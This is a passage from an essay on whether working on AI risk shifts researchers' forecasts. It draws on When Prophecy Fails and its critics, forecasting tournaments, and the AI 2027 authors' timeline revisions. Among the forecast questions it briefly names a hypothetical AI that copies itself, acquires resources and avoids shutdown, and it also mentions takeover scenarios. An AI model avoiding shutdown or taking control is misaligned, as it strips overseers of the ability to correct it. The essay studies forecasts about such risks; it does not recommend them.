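The first two conditions make the belief hard to give up, and the next two make the failure hard to deny. Believers who have each other's support can then relieve the dissonance by winning converts, because a belief seems more plausible when more people share it. The book reported that members who had weaker convictions or no fellow believers around them were more likely to drift away.

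A writer for Discover magazine doubted this account based only on the book. The group broke up within a few weeks, and there was little evidence that most members kept believing for more than a few days. The writer was also unconvinced that those who had sacrificed the most stayed the most faithful. Even if they did, they may have sacrificed more because they already believed more firmly.

### What the sealed box contained

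Festinger's papers are in a library at the University of Michigan. His family asked for one box to stay closed for 70 years, until 2025, according to Lyman's *How scientists misled the world about faith*. The box holds the team's research notes, telephone logs and transcripts, and some of Martin's messages. The political scientist Thomas Kelly compared these with the book and with UFO magazines of the 1950s. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), he concluded that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

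The book's argument depends on the group having hardly recruited before the flood date and recruited eagerly afterwards. But from April 1954 Martin was writing down messages that told her to spread the news. According to the book, Laughead sent his first letter about the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers, and apparently none of them printed it. Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*, with a sequel in October. Martin also taught local high school students, which annoyed the police and parents. In their own notes, Festinger and Schachter described members trying to persuade five visiting boys before the flood date, and called it "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

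The book also treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to the door selling cemetery plots, and the book counted this as part of the quiet period. On 18 December, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for more than an hour and a half, and the book presented this as an example of the new enthusiasm.

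Some of Kelly's evidence, including the sergeant's visit and Riecken's 18 December note about "a great deal of proselytizing", dates from after the group had waited in vain for a saucer on 17 December. A defender of the book could therefore argue that these events followed a failure, although Riecken attributed the activity in his note to newspaper publicity. That argument doesn't apply to the magazine letters or the teaching of students, which began well before any saucer had failed to arrive.

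Kelly's evidence about what happened to the belief is more mixed. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected saucers to pick her up physically. Kelly calls this recanting, but she may also have been saving face, since she denied having held the belief rather than admitting it was wrong. Laughead suggested to the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted, so he was excusing the prophecy as much as retreating from it.

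Martin's later teachings are stronger evidence. She taught for decades as Sister Thedra, and none of the 24 volumes of teachings her followers compiled defends the prediction or repeats the message that God had called off the flood. Her new students already believed in her psychic powers and would probably have accepted both. Kelly found no sign that the Laugheads promoted the failed prophecy either, although they continued to write and talk about aliens.

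Kelly accepts that the new message persuaded some members for a while. But on Christmas Day, four days after the predicted date, an observer saw no leadership or recruiting. The authors suggested that legal trouble had destroyed the movement. Martin left Chicago under threat of commitment to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. These pressures make the break-up weaker evidence that members had stopped believing, but evidence that belief grew is still missing.

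### Observers who strengthened the belief

Riecken, the second author, did more than observe the group. Martin called him Brother Henry and told him he was the favourite son of God. In early December, Riecken wrote that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it a message.

When no saucer came on the night of 20 December, Martin wrote a first explanation. Riecken mocked it and walked out, and Laughead followed him. Riecken told him he was struggling with doubt and asked for help. Laughead answered with a long speech, saying he had given up almost everything and could not go back. "I can't afford to doubt," he said. "I have to believe." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened and started writing the message that God had spared the world.

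Laughead's speech is the case's most vivid evidence that sacrifice can sustain belief. He gave his losses, not any sign from the sky, as his reason for believing. But he was answering a plea for reassurance from Riecken, whom the group revered, and he may have been persuading himself as he spoke. Without that plea, he might have said something quite different or nothing at all.

Other observers gave the members what looked like evidence. Liz Williams introduced herself with an invented dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood. Martin took her arrival and another observer's as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams later faked messages from space for a member she disliked. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that observers at times made up about a third of the group. Some of the members' confidence was therefore a response to false evidence and cannot count as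 belief drift.

The team also put its study ahead of the family's welfare. Laughead's sister feared that his children were being neglected, and a psychologist visited the house to check. Williams told the psychologist that she was a covert researcher and that the investigation should stop. University officials supported Williams, and the investigation ended. In January 1955, to get interviews and private documents, Riecken posed as an "earthly verifier" whose task was to compare members' accounts with what the space beings already knew.

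One of the book's examples of lasting faith appears to be false. It describes a believer who kept a sealed box of prophecies and would not break the seal, even to retrieve his own papers. According to the notes, Riecken had given the box to one of the paid observers.

### How much of the old account survives

Some scholars accept much of this criticism but think Kelly goes too far. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure. Gulyas also thinks a flawed study does less damage to the idea of cognitive dissonance than Kelly supposes. The idea has other support and other problems, including laboratory tests in which students argued against their own view.

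Kelly answers the first point by arguing that only belief in Martin's prophecy should count. Martin and the Laugheads believed in aliens and psychic messages before they met, and such beliefs were common in their circles. The book itself applies this standard to older movements. It does not assume that the Millerites, who had predicted Christ's return in 1844, would abandon Christianity when he failed to appear.

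The two positions are compatible if people can give up a dated prediction while becoming more attached to the general view behind it. But the case can't show that sacrifice deepened the Laugheads' attachment. Nobody measured their beliefs before and after, and by 1955 they had lost many of their ties to people outside UFO circles, which could also explain the change.

Deliberate deceit is also harder to establish than the errors. The notes prove that the authors left out or played down recruiting and interference they knew about, but they could still have believed that recruiting had increased. Festinger's next book makes this charitable reading harder to accept, because he wrote that 25 to 30 people had believed completely. *When Prophecy Fails* had counted only eight heavily committed people among the 33 who attended meetings in Michigan.

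The case therefore doesn't prove that making sacrifices for a belief strengthens it after events have refuted it, nor does it prove the opposite. The group was small, full of observers, and in trouble with the authorities, so it is poor evidence for any general rule.

### Other groups that named a date

A better test came in 1980 from Missoula, Montana, where a chiropractor named Leland Jensen led a small sect that had split from the Baha'i faith. Jensen predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April. For *When The Bombs Drop* (1983), Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins studied the sect with Jensen's permission and spent the night in its fallout shelters.

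About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. Some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near Jensen, and many had run up large debts. The sect met all five of Festinger's conditions, but its members' conviction and recruiting declined after no bombs fell. Some members waited months before admitting how shaken they had been.

Balch and colleagues argued that social circumstances matter more than psychological forces. Jensen's followers were spread across many shelters and had little information in the first few days. Martin's followers spent the decisive night in one house, where a man they revered told them that his faith had returned.

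An earlier group, the Church of the True Word, also expected a nuclear attack. Of the 135 members who entered shelters, 103 stayed underground for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out. According to a 1962 study by Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden, the members kept their faith and decided that God had been testing them, but they made no effort to win converts. Their continued faith supports half of Festinger's prediction. Because the researchers interviewed them only afterwards, the study can't show whether their belief had grown.

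Jensen's sect went on to name more dates. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, counted twenty between 1980 and 1995. Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, behaved much as Festinger would have predicted. After each failure they sent out press releases, explained that they had been right in some other sense, and called for more recruiting. In 1994 Chase claimed a perfect record. Most ordinary members instead learned to treat each date with reservations and got on with their lives. By 1986 the sect had dismantled its shelters.

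Dissonance theory predicts this difference, because the leaders had made the strongest public commitments. But they also had the most to lose by admitting a mistake, and a press release is weak evidence of its author's private beliefs. The members' behaviour is easier to interpret. They stayed in the group but stopped making expensive preparations, which suggests that they had learned something from the repeated failures.

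Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, reviewed the published cases and found that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy was the end of the group. Scholars of religion have often concluded that such groups usually survive, a view Kelly attributes partly to survivorship bias. Suppose 100 groups make failed predictions, and 70 dissolve while 30 survive. If scholars later find 27 of the survivors but only 7 of the dissolved groups, they will conclude that about 79% survive, when the true figure is 30%.

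Former members may go on believing alone after their group breaks up. Groups did better if they had based their predictions on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible, rather than on a leader's own revelations. Their members could decide that someone had misread the text and keep trusting it.

### Where the comparison with AI forecasters fails

The book has had some influence on people who worry about AI. Yudkowsky, for example, used it as a source for an essay on how a group's beliefs can become more extreme when its doubters leave. This can happen without anyone becoming more confident. Suppose five members of a group give its central claim a 90% chance and five give it 50%. Bad news lowers everyone's confidence by 10 points, and the five doubters then leave. Surveys of the group before and after would show its average confidence rising from 70% to 80%, although every member had become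 less confident.

The same thing could happen in a specialty built around short timelines if the researchers who had more doubts moved to other work after a disappointing year. Anyone looking for belief drift there would also have to survey the people who left.

The comparison with failed prophecies is much weaker for the researcher who gives automation by the end of 2028 a 15% chance. She has made commitments that are hard to undo, and her colleagues may support her, so she meets two of Festinger's conditions. But she doesn't hold the belief with deep conviction, and if 2028 ended without automation, that would not refute her forecast, because she thought that outcome much more likely. A colleague who had publicly given automation by then a 97% chance would be closer to Jensen's position.

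The researcher's forecast has a deadline, which makes its probability different from Chase's reservations, although the two may look alike. Before one of his predicted dates, Chase said he did not care whether the bombing came that day or the next year, because it was certain to happen eventually. No date that passed without a bombing could therefore have counted against him.

Martin's followers also had no way to check the prophecy before the night itself, whereas AI forecasters can measure progress every few months and publicly revise their estimates long before a deadline. Forecasters can still be stubborn, but a researcher who resists revising an estimate is more like the stock analysts who clung to their own earnings forecasts than like Martin's followers.

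Failed prophecies are even less of a guide to belief in the takeover scenario, which usually has no date on which it could fail.

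## Why AI risk specialists and superforecasters disagree

Two people can disagree about a takeover scenario for decades without events proving either of them wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested whether discussion could narrow such disagreements. It brought together superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years, and specialists on AI and other dangers to humanity. The specialists gave much higher estimates of the danger from AI, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

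Belief drift could partly explain the disagreement, because the specialists were estimating dangers in their own fields. Selection or the specialists' greater knowledge could also be part of the reason.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made their own forecasts, then worked in teams and revised them. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so for long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. They also paid for persuasive arguments.

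The first two rows below, from a post by the institute and Rose Hadshar, compare superforecasters with the AI experts. The last two, from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, also include experts on other dangers.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
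| Any cause kills at least a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |
| Any cause leads to human extinction | 6% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

The format may partly explain the disagreement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement complained that the written exchanges were slow, and one suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

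The experts who took part were also not typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as one of its main causes. Many may have been worried about AI before they worked on it.

Different expectations about when AI will become powerful explain only some of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could replace human labour or transform the world to the same extent. Under that assumption, superforecasters raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI experts who answered raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

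The two groups disagreed much less about what to do. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters could therefore favour preparing for an AI catastrophe while thinking it very unlikely, as the researcher with the 15% credence does. But the superforecasters were answering a hypothetical question and had not spent years acting on their answer.

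### Eight weeks between two camps

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a narrower subject. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had suggested the worried participants.

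Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Some of that fall had little to do with the discussions. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because public and policymaker attention to AI risk had grown after the release of GPT-4. Still, several people who had invested much of their working lives in the subject lowered their estimates within two months, which is some evidence that such people can respond to good news.

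The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. In one of the report's illustrations, a person who gives catastrophe a 25% chance identifies an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it does not, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Her present forecast is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

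0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would take such a demonstration more seriously than a theoretical argument, while worried participants would be reassured if years passed without one. But for a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between their forecasts by only about 1.2 points on average.

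Rosenberg and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to expectations about the more distant future. Both camps thought AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group and the sceptics gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, of AI causing extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery over the next thousand years.

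These dates reflected different ways of thinking about the future. Sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants were more willing to rely on such arguments, and started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals.

A person could have either outlook long before choosing a career. Someone who trusts long theoretical arguments is more likely to find the case for AI risk convincing, and so to work on it. But years of making such arguments could also increase a person's trust in them. The project did not measure anyone's outlook before they entered the field.

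Adversarial collaborations also rarely end with one side converted. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried one on various subjects said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Persistent disagreement about AI therefore needs no special explanation based on AI careers.

### What events have shown so far

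By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that later happened. The first three are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

| AI result | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
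|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. We might have expected the AI specialists to overestimate it if their work had made them exaggerate. However, the four results should not count as four independent tests, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

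Specialists did worse than superforecasters on some other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median specialist had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, and that expectation was more accurate for AI than for hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

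People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than people who did badly, so we can't yet use their scores to decide whose estimates for 2100 to trust.

Another survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, analyses forecasts by 421 people closer to the short-timelines community, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than humans, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

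Their forecasts for the end of 2025 were not generally too high. The median forecast was almost exactly right for a test of machine-learning research and another of advanced mathematics. It was too high for a programming test (88%, when the best score was 80.9%) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, when the best was 82%). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. But they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

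On forecasts one year ahead, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. This is mildly reassuring about short-timeline forecasters, but forecasts over such a short period are unlikely to drift far, because new test results would soon correct them.

### Superforecasters catch up

The gap in 2022 could have arisen because specialists had already noticed things about AI that superforecasters had not. If so, we would expect superforecasters to move towards the specialists as the evidence became easier to see. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed many of the same people repeatedly since summer 2025, offers a partial test. Its experts are a broader group than the AI risk specialists of 2022 and include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers.

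*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave about nine months apart. They predicted AI's importance in 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17.

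By spring 2026, superforecasters expected some developments sooner than the experts did. Their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. The survey defined this as affordable AI that outperforms most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Both dates are conditional on it arriving this century, which each group thought 80% likely. The median superforecaster also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

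*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found a similar pattern for harm. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts a 62% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. These figures are close to the superforecasters' 2.13% and the specialists' 12% in 2022. Disagreement about the pace of progress alone could therefore produce much of a gap that size, although the questions and the people were different.

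The superforecasters' change of view helps us think about belief drift because few of them have built careers on AI arriving soon. When their forecasts rise along with the experts', the most likely reason is news that both groups have seen. An AI specialist whose credence has doubled since 2022 may have drifted, but people outside her field have also changed their minds a great deal.

### How selection alone can produce the gap

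Suppose 1,000 people have opinions about how likely a scenario is, and some go on to work on it. Those who think it is likely have more reason to do so.

| Credence | Number of people | Share who enter the field | Number who enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| 10% | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| 30% | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| 60% | 50 | 40% | 20 |

The average credence of all 1,000 people is 11.5%. The 70 who enter the field average

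(5 × 2% + 15 × 10% + 30 × 30% + 20 × 60%) / 70 = 32%.

The other 930 people give the scenario an average probability of about 10%. No one has changed their mind, and the difference doesn't require anyone to be biased. It looks even larger in medians, which the institute used to report the tournament's results. The median person who entered the field gives the scenario a 30% chance, compared with 2% for the median person outside it.

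Now suppose that working in the field does cause drift, and that it raises entrants' credences by a quarter of a standard deviation, about the size of the gap between opposing debaters' factual beliefs. The standard deviation of the entrants' credences is about 20 points, so drift would add 5 points. In a survey, they would then average about 37%, about 27 points above everyone else, and drift would account for less than a fifth of that difference.

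The numbers are invented, and with different ones drift could account for more of the gap. But an outsider who sees only the 37% and the 10% can't tell how much of the gap came from selection or which group is closer to the truth. If the evidence supports 40%, the people outside the field are making the larger mistake.

### Motives on every side

A critic of AI risk research might say that specialists have a motive to believe in the danger. Their salaries, their standing among colleagues and their sense of doing something important depend on it. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people judge evidence more favourably because they want a conclusion to be true.

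The same charge applies equally to other people. Employees of AI companies have a motive to play down the danger, because their income depends on the technology and they would rather think they are building something wonderful. Sceptics outside the companies may fear sounding like cranks. Superforecasters have earned their reputations partly by assuming that things change slowly, and may be reluctant to give up that habit. The charge would also apply to anyone who works on nuclear war or climate change, so a motive alone can't explain why specialists and superforecasters disagree more about AI than about nuclear war.

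This reply doesn't prove that the biases are equally strong or that they cancel out. The forensic psychologists in the earlier experiment leaned towards whichever side had hired them, which suggests that such pressures can work in both directions. Naming someone's motive doesn't show how strong these pressures are in AI research.

A more testable suggestion from Karger and colleagues is that participants may have searched for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so on questions about the distant future, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed. This could explain why the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

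Both findings also have innocent explanations. In most accounts of AI takeover, the danger comes only once AI systems are far more capable than they were in 2022, so someone who accepts one should give high estimates for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024. People who spend their time with worried colleagues will also tend to overestimate how worried everyone is, even without wanting to believe it.

Tournament participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. An AI specialist's motives don't easily explain this pattern, because a person whose job depends on AI risk gains little from giving a high estimate for nuclear war. Some general difference, such as how dangerous a person thinks the world is or how she handles small probabilities, probably affects all of her answers.

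People's estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on the format in which they answer. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% if people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million if they answered in odds. Specialists and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, so the format should affect them less. But even a small part of that effect would be larger than any plausible drift in their estimates, so a survey looking for drift has to ask the question in exactly the same way each time.

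### Following people into the field

Short of randomly assigning careers, the best way to separate selection from drift is to ask people for their forecasts before they enter the field and again some years later. Repeated surveys of different people can't do this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the median date for human-level AI in surveys of researchers moved from 2061 to 2047. It treats how much of that change was a response to progress as an open question. The people who answered also changed from one survey to the next.

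In the invented example, 150 people start with a credence of 30%. Of these, 30 enter the field and 120 do not. Suppose that three years later the entrants average 38% and the others 33%. Selection on the original credence can't explain the 5-point difference, because everyone started at the same level. Making the same comparison within each of the four starting-credence groups would use all 1,000 people. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the survey would have about a 70% chance of detecting a 5-point drift.

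It would still leave two problems. Someone whose credence is already rising is more likely to change careers, so she might have reached 38% in her old job too. Entrants also learn things on the job, so the people who stayed outside would need to see the same arguments and results.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests that newcomers' views can change quickly. Researchers surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event that included a talk on AI risk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their views less.

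The audience had chosen to attend and were not people starting a career, and there was no comparison group. Some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. But if a single event can move newcomers by 20 points, the timing of the first survey matters a lot. A survey that began on the first day of a new job would miss the effect of the talks and reading that led people to apply. Starting a year earlier would capture that effect, but researchers could then mistake what people had learned for the effect of the work.

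The institute's panel already collects repeated forecasts from the same people, which is part of what such a study needs. If it also recorded when panellists started or stopped working on AI risk, researchers could compare their forecasts before and after the change with those of panellists who began with the same credence but didn't make the change. People who leave the field would be especially informative. If their forecasts fell afterwards, while those of former colleagues who had seen the same evidence did not, that would suggest that the work had been keeping their forecasts higher.

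## How authors of short-timeline scenarios have revised their forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, have published an unusually detailed record of their predictions, so outsiders can follow how their views have changed. In April 2025, they and three co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known scenario that gave their best guess at how AI would develop, with dates and figures. In the scenario, AI takes over programming early in 2027, then AI research, and far surpasses humans by the end of the year.

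Lifland's position resembles that of the researcher with the 15% credence. In January 2024, when the team began its first draft, his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2038, meaning he thought it equally likely to come before or after then. He spent the next 15 months helping write a story in which it arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo already expected AGI in 2027. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the team based the scenario's dates roughly on Kokotajlo's median at the time.

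*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and a more hopeful one in which they slow down. Explaining a second outcome removed most of the baseball fans' bias in Hirt and Markman's experiment. But both endings start from roughly the same premises, so writing the second one would not have reminded anyone that AGI might take another 20 years.

### What drift would predict

A reader looking for drift could find it in almost any series of revisions, so it helps to state the predictions before examining the forecasts. If writing and defending the scenario strongly affected its authors, we should expect them to shorten their timelines readily after fast progress and seldom lengthen them after slow progress. When events fall behind the scenario, we should expect them to find new reasons to keep the same dates, much as Tetlock's political experts explained away their failed predictions.

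If scenario authors follow the evidence instead, their timelines should lengthen when progress is slower than they expected and shorten when it is faster, and other informed people's timelines should move the same way. The authors should also keep using the measures of progress they chose in advance, or have a good reason for changing them.

Someone who always expects AGI in five years will make her predicted date a year later every year, even if she learns nothing new. A later date is therefore clear evidence that a forecaster has changed her mind only if she also expects a longer wait for AGI than before.

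The forecasts also concern three different events:

- **Automated coding:** a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **AGI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

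### Before the scenario came out

The medians below come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. A dash means no figure is known.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
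| December 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |

Kokotajlo's first two figures are rough conversions of the probabilities he gave for 2040, and his third is for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. He still clearly had short timelines several years before he wrote the scenario, so his beliefs may have led him to the project, which would be a selection effect. His median fell from 2029 to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI. He could have learned things there that outsiders did not know or absorbed his colleagues' views, or his own views could have drifted.

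Lifland's median fell by seven years while he was working on *AI 2027*, which is consistent with drift. He wrote that he had forgotten why he moved from 2038 to 2035, but thought it was partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". He attributed the later changes to AI systems scoring higher than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, and to early versions of the team's own forecasting model giving earlier dates than he expected.

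Someone who changes their mind because of a model they helped build may be learning from it, or may be persuading themselves with their own argument. The model Lifland helped build contained mistakes, and he moved his forecast later when the team corrected them in July 2025. He had also kept his median forecast for superhuman coding later than the model's, in case the model was wrong.

Kokotajlo's median moved the other way during the same period, from 2027 to 2028. He credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, but said he probably found it convincing because events such as a slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. If writing the scenario had pulled both men's forecasts towards 2027, his should have stayed there. The gap between their medians shrank from 11 years to 3, which looks more like the result of two colleagues influencing each other.

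### Every revision since publication

| Date | Forecaster | Event | Old median | New median | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and signs that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | End of 2029 | Broad agreement with Ryan Greenblatt's analysis |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | End of 2029 | About 2030 | Events moving more slowly than in the scenario |
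| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2033 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | About 2030 | December 2030 | None in the team's list |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | 2035 | January 2035 | The new model, with his own adjustments |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coding | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster progress on coding tasks, and an impressive new model |
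| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coding | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress on coding tasks |
| August 2026 | Both | Automated coding | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Slightly earlier | Two new forecasting methods and new evidence |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | 2029 or later | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

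Kokotajlo and Lifland both lengthened their forecasts in the nine months after AI 2027 was published, although they had just staked their reputations on the scenario. Their median dates moved later by more than the nine months that had passed. Kokotajlo's median was a little over three years away in April 2025 and almost five years away by January 2026, while Lifland's went from about six years away to nine. Such changes would be rare if acting on a scenario strongly pushed researchers toward believing it.

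The changes also brought some embarrassing coverage from *The Guardian*, which reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity, and from other outlets. The AI Futures Project replied that several of these articles had compared the wrong numbers. The scenario's year, 2027, was the team's single most likely year for AGI, not its median. If AGI had a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in each of many later years, 2027 would be the most likely year even though AGI would probably come later.

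Kokotajlo had publicly given 2028 as his median two months before publication, which suggests that this explanation was not invented after the fact. The team admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

The forecasts began to shorten again in April 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their median forecasts for AGI forward by about a year and a half. The main evidence was METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of its doubling time from about 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5.

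Kokotajlo also changed his mind about how long the tasks would have to be. He had thought that AI could replace human programmers once it could complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, and he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him. Getting from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. At four months each, lowering the requirement brings the date forward by about

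1.6 × 4 = 6.4 months,

or roughly a third of his revision. The calculation is rough, because his full model doesn't assume steady doubling. But it shows how much can depend on one person's impression of a new system, where drift would be hard to notice.

### How the authors dealt with misses

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were no longer satisfied with time horizons as a forecasting method, because nobody knew what length of task would correspond to full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they added two other methods, one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers and one that extrapolates AI companies' revenue.

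The team had no embarrassing result to hide when it changed its measure, because time horizons, the old measure, had recently been growing faster than the team expected. The team also kept the old measure as one of its three methods, and all three gave similar dates.

The AI Futures Project was less strict about its largest error, a forecast of how prominent AI would be in a public opinion survey. It wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier even though the survey showed no change. It may be right, but Tetlock's experts defended themselves in a similar way. The team simply reported an apparent miss on another prediction, that China would have combined its AI projects by mid-2026.

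The team acknowledged that it might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing figures for the model. To guard against this, its members tried not to look at the results before choosing, although Lifland had seen those of a simplified version. The August update also settled an ambiguity by specifying that the forecasts were for AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies deliberately slowing it down. Anyone who had previously allowed for a slowdown could now give an earlier date without believing that AI was any closer.

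### The revisions beside measured progress

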